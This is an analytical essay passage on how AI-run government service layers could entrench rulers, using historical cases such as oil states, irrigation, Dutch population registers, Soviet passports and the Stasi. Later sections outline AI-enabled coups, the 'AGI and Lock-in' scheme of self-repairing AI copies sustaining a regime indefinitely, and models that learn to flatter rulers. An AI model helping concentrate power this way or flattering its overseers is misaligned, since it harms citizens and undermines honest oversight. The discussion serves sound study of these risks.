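Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government is funded largely by income from outside the domestic economy, such as payments for oil, rather than by its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a partial preview of government funded by AI. Rulers of rentier states can leave people untaxed, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and can use the outside income to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

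Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead, because countries with oil may differ in other ways that affect democracy. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not make countries less democratic.

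In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harmful effect began only around the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, but many governments then took over the industry and collected the profit themselves. This explanation seems plausible, though it lets Ross keep his theory by narrowing the period it covers.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the main AI systems might resemble a modern oil state. One that had to persuade private or foreign companies to pay tax might still depend heavily on its citizens. It would also depend on the companies, which could use that dependence for their own ends.

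It also matters whether democracy came before oil wealth. Norway was a stable democracy long before it discovered oil, and it has remained one. The Gulf monarchies, which had no democratic tradition, give their citizens few political rights but generous benefits, so a government that doesn't need its people may still provide for them.

Oil states may also get outside help more easily in a crisis. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes Chenoweth's finding that movements nearly always succeeded if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at their peak. The exceptions it names, Bahrain and Brunei, are both oil-funded monarchies. Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain, so the king did not have to rely only on his own forces. Two cases prove little, but AI might one day give many rulers a similar alternative to relying on their own forces.

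### Are protest movements failing more often?

Chenoweth's data suggests that citizens are finding it harder to resist. The data covers campaigns to remove a national government or win independence, and a campaign generally counts as successful if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. In the 1990s, as many as 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Between 2010 and 2019, fewer than 34 percent did, compared with 8 percent of violent ones.

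The most recent restatement, in Harvard Magazine in July 2025, still puts the success rate of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 below 34 percent. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, count 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, or 46 percent. That overall rate is consistent with a high rate in the 1990s and a much lower one after 2010.

There are several possible explanations:

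- **Smaller movements.** The average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3 percent after 2010.
- **Weaker tactics.** Organisers can fill a square quickly through social media without building an organisation that could sustain a strike or negotiate.
- **More violence at the edges.** The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half, which gives governments an excuse for repression.
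- **Governments that learn.** Rulers watch for disloyal officers, infiltrate movements and share methods with one another.
- **Digital repression.** Online organising leaves records that governments can use to find and punish participants.
- **Less foreign pressure.** The United States and other democracies have put less effort into promoting democracy abroad.

In 2020 Chenoweth thought changes in the movements explained most of the decline. By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on governments, because armed revolts and campaigns for ordinary reforms were failing more often too. That suggests a common cause, but armed groups also lost much of their foreign funding when the Cold War ended, so their failures may have a separate explanation.

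The success rate could also have fallen partly because people started more campaigns that had little chance of winning. Organisers started 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the previous decade. If social media makes it easier to start a hopeless campaign, the success rate will fall even if governments are no stronger. For example, 60 campaigns with a 50 percent success rate would produce 30 victories, and 96 campaigns with a 33 percent rate would produce a similar number, about 32.

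Resistance also faces obstacles other than repression. Cebul notes that in countries where democracy is weakening, the leader is often genuinely popular, and voters may dislike the other party too much to protest alongside its supporters.

Some researchers also question Chenoweth's better-known conclusion that peaceful campaigns do much better than violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found misreported results and estimates that shifted with small, reasonable changes to the statistical model. They do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Their criticism does not address the decline since 2010, which is a simpler count, but it is a reason to be careful with data that depends on many judgements about what counts as a campaign or a success.

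These figures are very weak evidence about AI mediation layers, because most of the decline happened before governments had anything like them. The Chinese studies of facial recognition and local surveillance described earlier are more direct evidence that technology can reduce dissent.

### Tools that help people organise

Ordinary people can use the new technology as well, and digital tools clearly haven't made large protests impossible. Chenoweth and Cebul describe a wave of youth protests in 2025 that spread from Asia to Africa and Latin America, helped by social media. In Nepal, digital tools helped protesters bring down the government within days, and the protesters then used Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, to choose an interim one. Madagascar's president also lost power, though to a military coup. Other governments held on through extreme violence, including a crackdown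 in Tanzania that killed more than a thousand people.

AI could help with work that movements rarely have time for, such as drafting legal documents, translating for allies abroad and working out which of a ruler's supporters might change sides. In an example Chenoweth gives from Russia in 2018, a group trained an algorithm to recognise how a voter normally puts a ballot in a box, then ran it on more polling station video than any group of volunteers could have watched. It found hundreds of cases of people stuffing boxes with pre-marked ballots.

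A *personal AI agent*, which acts for one user, could also help people challenge decisions. Few people do so now. According to the research organisation KFF, Americans with health plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims in 2023, although insurers reversed 44 percent of the appealed refusals.

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 100,000 claims a year. If 1 percent of claimants appeal and 44 percent of those win, 440 people get their money. If agents raised the share who appeal to 20 percent, but only a quarter won because many of the added cases were weaker, 5,000 people would get their money. The agency might also make its decisions more carefully if it expected people to contest them.

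But such help has to be good. DoNotPay began as a chatbot that helped drivers appeal against parking fines, and its maker claimed in 2016 that it had overturned 160,000 of them in London and New York. The company later advertised it as a "robot lawyer". In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, ordered the company to pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether the service was as good as a lawyer.

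If AI agents help many more people appeal, tribunals could fall behind. A tribunal that can hear 2,000 appeals a year would need ten years to hear 20,000. The government might respond by having software decide the appeals, or by making them harder to file. Results may also be hard to predict once claimants' agents deal with the government's. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a scenario in which a kind of social scoring emerges from AI agents that interact in a welfare system.

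Agents could do most for people who don't know they have been treated badly. It can take hundreds of records to reveal a short delay for one group, and no single claimant has that many. An agent with several thousand users could collect them, if the users agreed. Its provider would then hold a list of people with complaints against the government, and the government might want that list.

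## What earlier technologies of rule did to the balance of power

Rulers kept lists of their subjects and made them depend on shared systems thousands of years before computers existed. Historians and economists have long argued about whether those systems made governments harsher or harder to resist. Some of their evidence covers centuries, which is not yet possible for studies of AI.

### Water and autocracy

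In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl August Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works led to despotic rule. Farmers in a dry region can't each bring water from a distant river, so someone has to assemble a large workforce to dig and clear the canals, and has to decide whose fields get water first. Wittfogel thought that before modern technology this required a powerful ruler, who could then take far more from farmers than a European king could. His examples included ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China.

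A ruler who controls a canal can take more from a farmer the worse she would do without it. Suppose she grows 100 sacks of grain a year with canal water and could grow 40 without it. The ruler can demand almost 60 sacks before she would be better off refusing. The political scientist Stephen Haber likewise points out in *Where Does Democracy Thrive* that the holder of the water rights can take a farmer's whole surplus.

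Historians and archaeologists rejected much of Wittfogel's theory. States existed for centuries before anyone built large irrigation works, so irrigation can't have created them. In Egypt, local landowners managed much of the water. The political scientist James C. Scott adds in *Against the Grain* that the earliest large settlements grew up in wetlands and did not need irrigation in the usual sense. States could also lead to irrigation works, since a ruler who already commands thousands of labourers can dig a canal more easily.

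In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) asked whether countries that depended on irrigation are less democratic today. Autocrats may build more canals, so the researchers needed a measure that a government couldn't change by digging them. They used soil and climate data to calculate the share of each country's farmland where irrigation would more than double the harvest, as they explain in an earlier version (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2012). Egypt scores 1, Jordan 0.54 and Britain 0.

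Countries whose farming depended on irrigation were about six points less democratic on a 21-point scale, slightly more than the five points that separated Algeria from Turkey in 2010. In an earlier version of the study, which covers 160 countries, the gap is about seven points and remains after accounting for oil and income. It appears both in former colonies and in countries that Europeans never colonised.

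This evidence is much better than Wittfogel's, but it still compares dry countries with wet ones. Many of the driest lie in a belt from Morocco to Central Asia and share much religious and imperial history, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the climate.

Bentzen and colleagues also change Wittfogel's explanation. They argue that landowners who monopolised water and good land became strong enough to oppose democracy, whether or not a despot ruled over them. Irrigation does predict unequal land ownership in their data. If they are right, someone other than the government may gain most when people depend on a shared necessity.

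### Harvests that a ruler can take

Dependence may also matter less than how easily a ruler can take what people produce. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that farming led to states because of *appropriability*, or how easily someone else can take the crop. Scholars since Adam Smith have mostly credited the surplus from farming, which fed officials and soldiers. Wheat is easy to take because farmers harvest it in a short season and have to store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Cassava, a starchy root, is harder to take because it can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it, and it rots soon after they dig it up.

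On this theory, a ruler does not need an existing surplus, because taxation can create one. Suppose 100 farmers grow 100 sacks of grain a year and eat all of it. A ruler begins to take 20 sacks, and over time hunger reduces the population to 70. Each farmer now has more land and can farm only the best of it, so the 70 grow 90 sacks, eat 70 and hand over 20.

The researchers tested the theory on more than 1,200 preindustrial societies described by anthropologists and others. Because rulers might have forced farmers to grow grain, the researchers used soil and climate to predict where grain had the greatest advantage over roots. Societies that grew grain had more levels of authority above the village. Those that grew roots had about as few as societies that did not farm, and fertile land by itself made no clear difference. A similar pattern appeared after 1492, when crops carried between the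 Americas and the rest of the world changed what grew best in many countries. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests is conclusive.

*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate the order in which farming practices and states arose. Grain farming probably came before states, while intensive agriculture was as likely to follow states as to cause them. States were much more likely than other societies to give up roots, fruit and vegetables as main crops, perhaps because rulers pushed farmers towards crops they could tax. But 14 of the 90 states in the data did not depend on grain.

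Evidence from southern Iraq supports a more favorable view of early rulers. Around 2850 BCE, a river there changed course and left some farmland dry. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) found that these places became 13 percentage points more likely to belong to a state, compared with an average of 6 percent. Canals and records of tribute became more common too. A ruler who only wanted to take harvests would have lost interest in the dry land. The paper concludes that communities formed governments because they needed somebody to coordinate the canals. It adds that a government with enough power to do this could later use it to repress people, so the cooperative and extractive theories of government may both be right.

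These studies explain why states arose, not how harsh they were. Levels of authority are closer to what Mann called infrastructural power than to despotic power. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, scored 31 past polities on how autocratic they were, using evidence such as whether the ruler's palace was more than five times the size of an average home. More populous polities were not much more autocratic than smaller ones. Autocracy was most closely associated with rulers who relied on external resources, such as mines or trade routes, rather than on broad taxes on their own people. Taxable crops may therefore have helped rulers build states, and reliance on taxpayers may then have led some of them to share power. The sample is small and the researchers did the scoring themselves, so the correlation is suggestive at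 best.

### Surnames and legibility

A ruler who wants grain has to know who owes it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott called a society *legible* to the extent that officials have recorded it in a form they can read and act on. Fixed surnames are one of his examples of what makes a society legible.

In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, complained that many Filipinos had no permanent surname and that members of one family often used different ones. His officials compiled a catalogue of surnames and sent parts of it to each province, where local officials gave every family a name. Some towns received only a page or two, so nearly everyone there got a surname beginning with the same letter. Clavería also told teachers not to let their pupils use any other name.

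Before people had fixed surnames, an outside official looking for a particular man had to ask the neighbours, who could pretend not to know him. Once the man had a fixed surname, the official could look him up in the tax roll, the parish records and the list of men who owed labour. The neighbours lost some of their power to protect him, much as caseworkers lose power when software makes the decision. The surname also helped his widow, who could more easily prove her claim to his land.

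Scott didn't think legibility alone leads to tyranny. In his view, disasters such as Soviet collectivisation also required planners with great faith in their own schemes, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Most countries with surnames and land registers have not had all three at once, but a country's government can change much faster than its records do.

### The Dutch population registers

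The Netherlands was a stable democracy when it built one of Europe's most complete population registers in the 1930s. Municipalities kept a card on each resident that included their religion. The aim was to follow people "from cradle to grave" (Responsible Data, *Dangerous Data*).

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register with their municipality, and around 160,000 people did so, including some with only one Jewish grandparent. Municipal staff could check the forms against the cards in their own registers. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national inspectorate of registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. Officials stamped a J on the cards of Jews. Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942, and about 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands died.

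Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, treat the Dutch registers as one of several cases in which population data contributed to human rights abuses. According to Responsible Data, 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France. It is tempting to blame the registers for the whole difference, but these countries also differed in other ways:

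- **The occupiers.** Nazi Party and SS officials had more influence in the Netherlands, while the German army ran Belgium and occupied France.
- **The local government.** France kept its own government, which helped to deport foreign Jews but was more reluctant to hand over French citizens.
- **The victims' position.** Most Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants, and many went into hiding early because they distrusted officials.
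- **Geography.** The Netherlands is flat and crowded, and no neutral country was close by.

The historians Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that survival also varied widely between Dutch towns, although every town kept the same kind of register. The registers almost certainly made the murders easier, but nobody can say how many more people would have lived if the towns had not kept them.

Officials' attitudes mattered too. *The administrative concealment of the fate of the persecuted Jews* (2022) compares how accurately and willingly municipalities, Lentz's inspectorate and the German-created Jewish Council handled data on Jews. The occupiers first wanted complete records, but later wanted officials to destroy or conceal them so that nobody would learn what had happened to the Jews.

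People risked their lives to destroy the records. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's register but destroyed only about 15 percent of the cards. A year later British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held copies of the identity card records.

An elected government can misuse such data without any invasion. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army detailed local counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army plan their removal to camps.

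### Soviet internal passports

The Dutch built their registers for ordinary administration, but the Soviet Union designed its internal passports to control where people lived. It introduced them in December 1932, during a famine that was driving peasants into the cities. City residents had to carry a passport, and the police stamped it with a *propiska*, a permit to live at a particular address.

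In Moscow, Leningrad and other restricted cities, Soviet police could refuse passports to former prisoners, dispossessed peasants and others the state didn't want there. Anyone refused a passport had to leave within days. Most workers on collective farms received no passport at all and usually needed the farm's consent to take a job elsewhere. The government did not decide to give them passports until 1974.

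Without a propiska, the residence stamp in a Soviet internal passport, a person could not legally hold a job or rent a home in a city. Employers and housing offices checked the stamp, so the police did not have to find every illegal resident themselves. The passport also recorded each person's ethnic nationality, at first as a routine detail. Officials later used it to select people for deportation and to keep Jews out of some universities.

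Even so, many people got around the rules. Factories short of workers pressed for exceptions, and Moscow let in many workers on temporary permits. Others bribed an official or married a resident for the address. Moscow's population roughly doubled between 1939 and 1989 despite the restrictions. But a worker on a temporary permit could lose her home along with her job, so she had good reason to stay out of trouble.

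The Soviet state lasted for almost six decades after it introduced internal passports. Censorship, the secret police and the army also kept it in power, so it is impossible to tell how much the passports contributed. Controls on where people could live outlasted the state. Russia promised freedom of movement in 1993, but Moscow continued to restrict who could register there for years, even after courts ruled against the restrictions.

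### What the Stasi's informers left behind

Researchers can measure the effects of surveillance more precisely in East Germany. In 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 unofficial informers, who reported on colleagues, friends and sometimes their own families. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied how this surveillance affected people after the state collapsed.

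The economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of a Stasi district border, because some district offices recruited more heavily than others throughout their territory. A simple comparison of places with many informers and places with few could have been misleading, since the Stasi may have recruited more people where it expected trouble. As an invented example, two neighbouring counties might have similar farms and factories, but one had five informers for every 1,000 residents and the other had three, because they answered to different offices.

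People from the more heavily watched counties had less trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. Lower trust could explain these economic differences if people who don't trust strangers are slower to start a business or take on a new partner. Districts also had their own party and government offices, so other differences between districts could explain part of the result. But large differences of that kind are less likely because the central government made most economic decisions.

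The result may not apply to surveillance by software. Stasi informers were usually people the victim knew, so East Germans had good reason to suspect one another. A system that reads everyone's messages might reduce trust in the government but leave friendships intact. It would then do less social damage than the Stasi, but people might also tolerate it more readily.

### Whether a technology can require a form of government

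Wittfogel thought that a technology could determine how people are ruled. Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, argued more broadly in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the first states. The authoritarian kind, such as the organised labour that built the pyramids, serves a central system that is "immensely powerful, but inherently unstable". The democratic kind consists of smaller tools that farmers and craftsmen control themselves.

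Mumford thought modern people accepted authoritarian technology as a bribe, which gave them abundant food, medicine and entertainment as long as they asked only for what the system provided. This describes the appeal of a good AI mediation layer fairly well. But "bribe" is a harsh word for a disability benefit that arrives on time, since the money may leave the recipient freer to say what she thinks.

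In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular political arrangement from those that are merely more compatible with one. His clearest example of the first kind is the atomic bomb, which even a democracy has to keep under strict central command. Supporters of solar power said it was compatible with a decentralised society, but it does not require one, because a large company can own solar panels too.

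Winner also told a story about Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks. According to the story, Moses kept the bridges over the Long Island parkways low so that buses could not pass, which kept out poor and Black people who didn't own cars. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that the rules already banned buses from those parkways. If so, the low bridges added little at the time, though they would have kept blocking buses after a repeal of the ban until they were rebuilt.

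Joerges's objection fits the view that institutions determine how people use a technology. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from irrigation itself. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared canals for centuries, and the officials they elect settle water disputes at a weekly public hearing. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes this and other systems that farmers ran themselves. Bentzen and colleagues reply that such systems tended not to last, and that rulers were likely to seize them where property rights were insecure.

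Printing dispersed power by ending the Catholic Church's control over what many Europeans read. The economist Jared Rubin (2014) found that European cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Rich trading cities might have attracted both printers and new ideas, so he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg set up his press, to predict which cities would get one early.

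Printing had this effect partly because Europe had many competing printers and many small states, so an author banned in one city could publish in another. In the Ottoman Empire, no press printed Turkish books for Muslim readers until the 1720s. Governments also used presses to produce tax forms and identity papers.

Winner's weaker claim seems to fit these cases best. A few guards at the head of a canal can cut off everyone downstream, so farmers need strong institutions like Valencia's to keep control of it, but nobody could shut down Europe's presses from one place. A government that puts many services behind one sign-on builds something more like the canal. AI models may be closer to presses, because no single organisation controls the supply.

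### What carries over to AI layers

The reasoning about canals applies quite directly to the AI layer. The more a claimant would lose without the layer, the more its controller can demand of her. But the irrigation study can't show what happens when a democracy adopts such a system, because it mainly covers places where landowners controlled the water long before most people could vote, and were able to stop democracy from arriving. Taking power back from people who already have votes, courts and newspapers may be much harder.

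Appropriability is probably more useful for thinking about AI layers. Money that passes through a layer resembles stored grain, because officials know how much there is and when it will arrive. Cash wages are more like cassava. Officials can also stop a payment remotely, whereas a tax collector had to travel to collect grain. Governments have legitimate reasons to move people from cash to digital payments, such as lower costs and less fraud, but the move also makes people's income easier to withhold.

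The Dutch case applies most directly to AI mediation layers, because every such layer needs some kind of population register. Even someone who trusts the present government has to consider who might inherit its records. In the Netherlands, 18 months passed between the order to register and the first deportations to the camps, and some people used the time to hide or escape. Software could produce a similar list in minutes. The records would also be harder to destroy. The Dutch resistance knew which building to burn, whereas ICE could not promise a court that it had found every copy of one Medicaid file.

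The older systems all needed many people. Clerks filled in the Dutch cards, housing managers checked Soviet stamps, and informers wrote the Stasi's reports. Some of them took bribes or looked away, which saved people the system was meant to catch. No ruler in these cases kept such control with only a few helpers, so the cases offer little guidance about the situation that most worries critics of AI.

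People also had less reason to like the older systems. Few Soviet citizens would have missed the propiska if it had disappeared. A good AI layer would help millions of people claim money and avoid queues, and many of them might oppose closing it, even if they distrusted the government that ran it.

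## Whether such control could last, and whose it would be

A ruler who can find opponents early and punish them easily can still lose power, and citizens are not the only threat. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by *nonconstitutional* means, which exclude natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. People inside the regime removed more than two-thirds of the 303 leaders whose manner of losing office he could establish. The last column of the table is conjecture.

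| How the leader fell | Leaders | What a mediation layer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | Make plotters easier to catch, but let a plot succeed with fewer people |
| A popular uprising | 32 | Make it less likely |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Make it less likely |
| Assassination | 20 | Change little |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Change little against an army, but give foreign hackers a new target |

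Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not the army took part. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites another dataset with a similar definition, in which coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015.

Suppose a ruler has a 5 percent chance of losing power each year, divided between these routes as in Svolik's count. He would then have an even chance of staying in power for at least about 13.5 years. If a mediation layer prevented every uprising and all public pressure, that figure would rise to about 17 years. If the layer prevented every insider plot instead, the figure would rise to more than 40. On these figures, a layer that controls only citizens would add little to a ruler's time in office.

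Dictators can lose power to a popular uprising or to their own army, but the two are connected. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. He promised higher salaries and then sent in the security forces, but protests spread and the army refused to keep using force. Svolik uses this as his example of a popular uprising, yet it succeeded because soldiers changed sides. An AI mediation layer that kept the crowd from forming might also have kept the army from turning against Ceaușescu.

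### Plots inside the palace

A layer could help plotters as it helps a ruler, by reducing the number of people they need, which leaves fewer who might expose the plot. Plotters have usually needed army units and the cooperation of several ministries. If the government's work runs through one layer, a few people who control its configuration might be able to lock the ruler's supporters out of their accounts and stop their pay. "AI-Enabled Coups" warns that a small group could use AI to replace the people a coup used to need.

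The ruler can respond by searching the layer's logs for signs that his colleagues are meeting in secret. He can also divide the permissions so that no small group can change the configuration alone, much as dictators have long kept rival security services to watch one another. But anyone who must approve a change can also block the ruler's own orders, so he would lose part of what made the layer attractive.

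Svolik explains how some dictators escape their allies' control. A dictator shares power with allies, but no court can enforce the bargain, so only their threat to replace him holds him back. Because a rebellion might fail, they may tolerate a small grab for power. After several of these, he may become too strong to remove, and Svolik calls such a ruler an *established autocrat*. If each grab had a one-in-ten chance of provoking a successful coup, he would survive ten of them about 35 percent of the time. Svolik expects few dictators to become established autocrats, though Stalin and Fidel Castro both did.

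Ruling councils that meet regularly under known rules make it harder for a leader to take power from his allies, because they can see what he is doing. They also prevent needless coups by allies who have misread him. An AI mediation layer could strengthen or weaken this check, depending on who can read the log of every change to its configuration. Council members would have less to fear from one another if they could all read it. If only the leader could, he could take control of one function after another without their noticing, which is probably the most direct way for a layer to prolong one person's rule.

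Established autocrats also lose power, but seldom to their allies. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke.

Svolik's figures describe leaders, but a regime can outlast many leaders. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Communist Party ruled until 1991. Control of a mediation layer could likewise pass from one leader to the next with little change for the people who depend on it. The figures also leave out elected governments, which mostly lose office at elections. An elected government that wanted to use a layer to avoid losing office would first have to weaken the elections or the courts, and the figures don't measure how hard that would be.

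### Arguments for very long rule

Some writers worry about control that lasts for centuries. In a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat", extracts of which he posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived so far by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan concluded that a regime lasts only if it can solve the problem of succession.

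Rival countries make this difficult. If a regime lets its future leaders see freer societies, they may lose faith in their own, but if it isolates them, the country falls dangerously behind. A world government would have no rivals and so would escape this dilemma, which is why Caplan considers it the great political danger. He considers the great technological danger to be anything that helps with succession, such as a treatment that greatly extends a dictator's life.

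In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent and calls its calculation "highly simplified". Both figures are guesses, and they may not refer to quite the same outcome.

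A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year, which is low for a dictatorship, would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it would need to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,400. It would therefore have to block almost every route to its downfall at once, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how a regime might do this in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, means roughly AI that can do any mental work people can do. Their argument has four main steps:

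1. The founders put their aims into AI systems that can apply them to new situations, perhaps by working out what the founders would have wanted.
2. The regime keeps identical copies in many places and uses them to repair any that are damaged.
3. AI systems do the work of officials, soldiers and police, so the regime doesn't need each new generation to believe in it.
4. If a system seems to be drifting from its original aims, the others compare it with a stored copy and replace it.

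Succession then stops being a problem, because the same officials can serve forever. Suppose each copy of the regime's founding aims has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year. With a single copy, the regime would probably lose those aims within a century. With five copies that fail independently and repair one another by majority vote, the yearly risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. The extra copies don't help if all five have the same flaw from the start.

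"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that such an institution could pursue almost any aim for millions of years if no outside power could defeat it. The paper claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on a similar idea to argue that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy". He could point only to some informal notes by Riedel and not to an in-depth technical report, a gap that the paper partly fills.

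Exact copying, one of the things the argument requires, already exists. An AI model is a file, and a government could store one today and run it in 50 years if it kept suitable computers. The other requirements are much harder to meet. Developers can't yet guarantee that a system will keep the aims they intended or apply them sensibly in a new situation, and Social Security's AI chief warned in 2026 that agents can behave unexpectedly. AI now does a good deal of office work and programming, but people still drive lorries, repair power lines and make up armies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest states of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, so very long rule seems to require an end to this reliance.

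In the forum discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one participant asks for any plausible account of such a system lasting more than a hundred generations. A reply suggests that a regime might genetically engineer people to be docile, and that technology is too unpredictable to rule such things out. That is reasonable, but unpredictable technology could also bring a regime down.

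Control could do great harm even if it lasted far less than a thousand years. If an AI mediation layer halved a ruler's yearly risk of falling from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, his chance of staying in power for 30 years would rise from 21 percent to 47 percent. That entrenchment would be serious, and it wouldn't require AGI.

### Rulers who punish bad news

One reason to doubt that such control would last is that frightened people don't tell rulers the truth, so the more they fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think of him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

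The same fear distorts reports of plain facts. In 1958 Chinese officials, under pressure to report record harvests, claimed about 375 million tonnes of grain, nearly double the true figure. The state took grain from farmers on the basis of such claims, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in "Spirals of Delusion" (2022) that AI could make this problem worse, even if it gathers far more information. Elections and open criticism force democracies to notice some of their mistakes. Authoritarian governments face less of this pressure, and an AI system that learns from their records may repeat their errors while appearing neutral.

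Suppose two towns each have 1,000 hungry people. In one, half of them complain, but in the other only 5 percent do, because police have visited people who complained before. A system that learns from complaints would count 500 in the first town and 50 in the second, and might send the first town ten times as much food. Ten more years of the same data wouldn't correct this, because people in the second town would still be afraid to complain.

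A ruler can partly avoid this problem by collecting data that doesn't depend on what people say. Satellite images of the fields might have exposed the false harvest claims of 1958, but they wouldn't have shown who was loyal, since people who hide their opinions from neighbours can hide them from software too.

Bad information also harms citizens well before it threatens the ruler. Mao remained China's leader until he died in 1976, although the famine weakened him within the party for a time. The dictator's dilemma is therefore a good reason to expect such a government to make terrible mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall.

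### Fires, thieves and foreign rivals

A single layer can also fail all at once. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 government systems offline. It also destroyed a shared drive where civil servants stored their work, which had no backup elsewhere. The fire did not threaten the survival of South Korea's democratic government. A ruler who had replaced most of his officials with AI systems would be in more trouble, because he would have few people left who could run the country without them.

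Keeping backups in several places would protect the layer against fire but give thieves more places to break in. Since 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a group of hackers who oppose the government of Belarus, have broken into state databases that include passport and police records, and have published the names of alleged police informers. The government survived, but its opponents were able to use the records it had collected to watch them.

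Rivals might prefer to take the layer over. Whoever wins a coup or an election would inherit it and could use it against the losers. A ruler who has used it against his opponents knows this, so he may fight harder to stay in office. But a party that expects to lose eventually has reason to limit the layer while it still can. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg made a similar argument in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), which explains strong constitutional courts as a kind of insurance for parties that might lose the next election.

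Outside competition would continue too. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a ruler who cut himself off from the world would struggle to keep his systems up to date. But a regime can survive falling behind. North Korea has been poor and isolated for decades, yet the same family has ruled it since 1948 and handed over power twice, helped by Chinese support and nuclear weapons.

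### The Chancellor Trap

The ruler may also lose control of the layer without losing office. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that power can pass to whoever prepares a ruler's information, while the ruler keeps the title and the right to decide. The cause is a *verification gap*. The ruler could in principle check what others tell him, but it would take far too much time, so he comes to rely on them. Niu finds three versions of this in Chinese history and matches each to a feature of current AI:

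| Dynasty | Who gained power | How they gained it | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | The chancellor | He made it dangerous to tell the emperor the truth | Models that learn to agree with people |
| Tang | Palace eunuchs who carried messages | They decided which reports the emperor saw first | Software that selects and ranks documents |
| Ming | Secretaries who drafted replies | The emperor usually approved their drafts | Drafts written by AI |

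The Qin case is a story about the chancellor Zhao Gao, who brought a deer to court in 207 BCE, while planning a revolt, and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some agreed with Zhao, some kept silent, and some said it was a deer. Zhao now knew who would contradict him, and he later had those officials prosecuted, which deprived the emperor of the people most likely to warn him.

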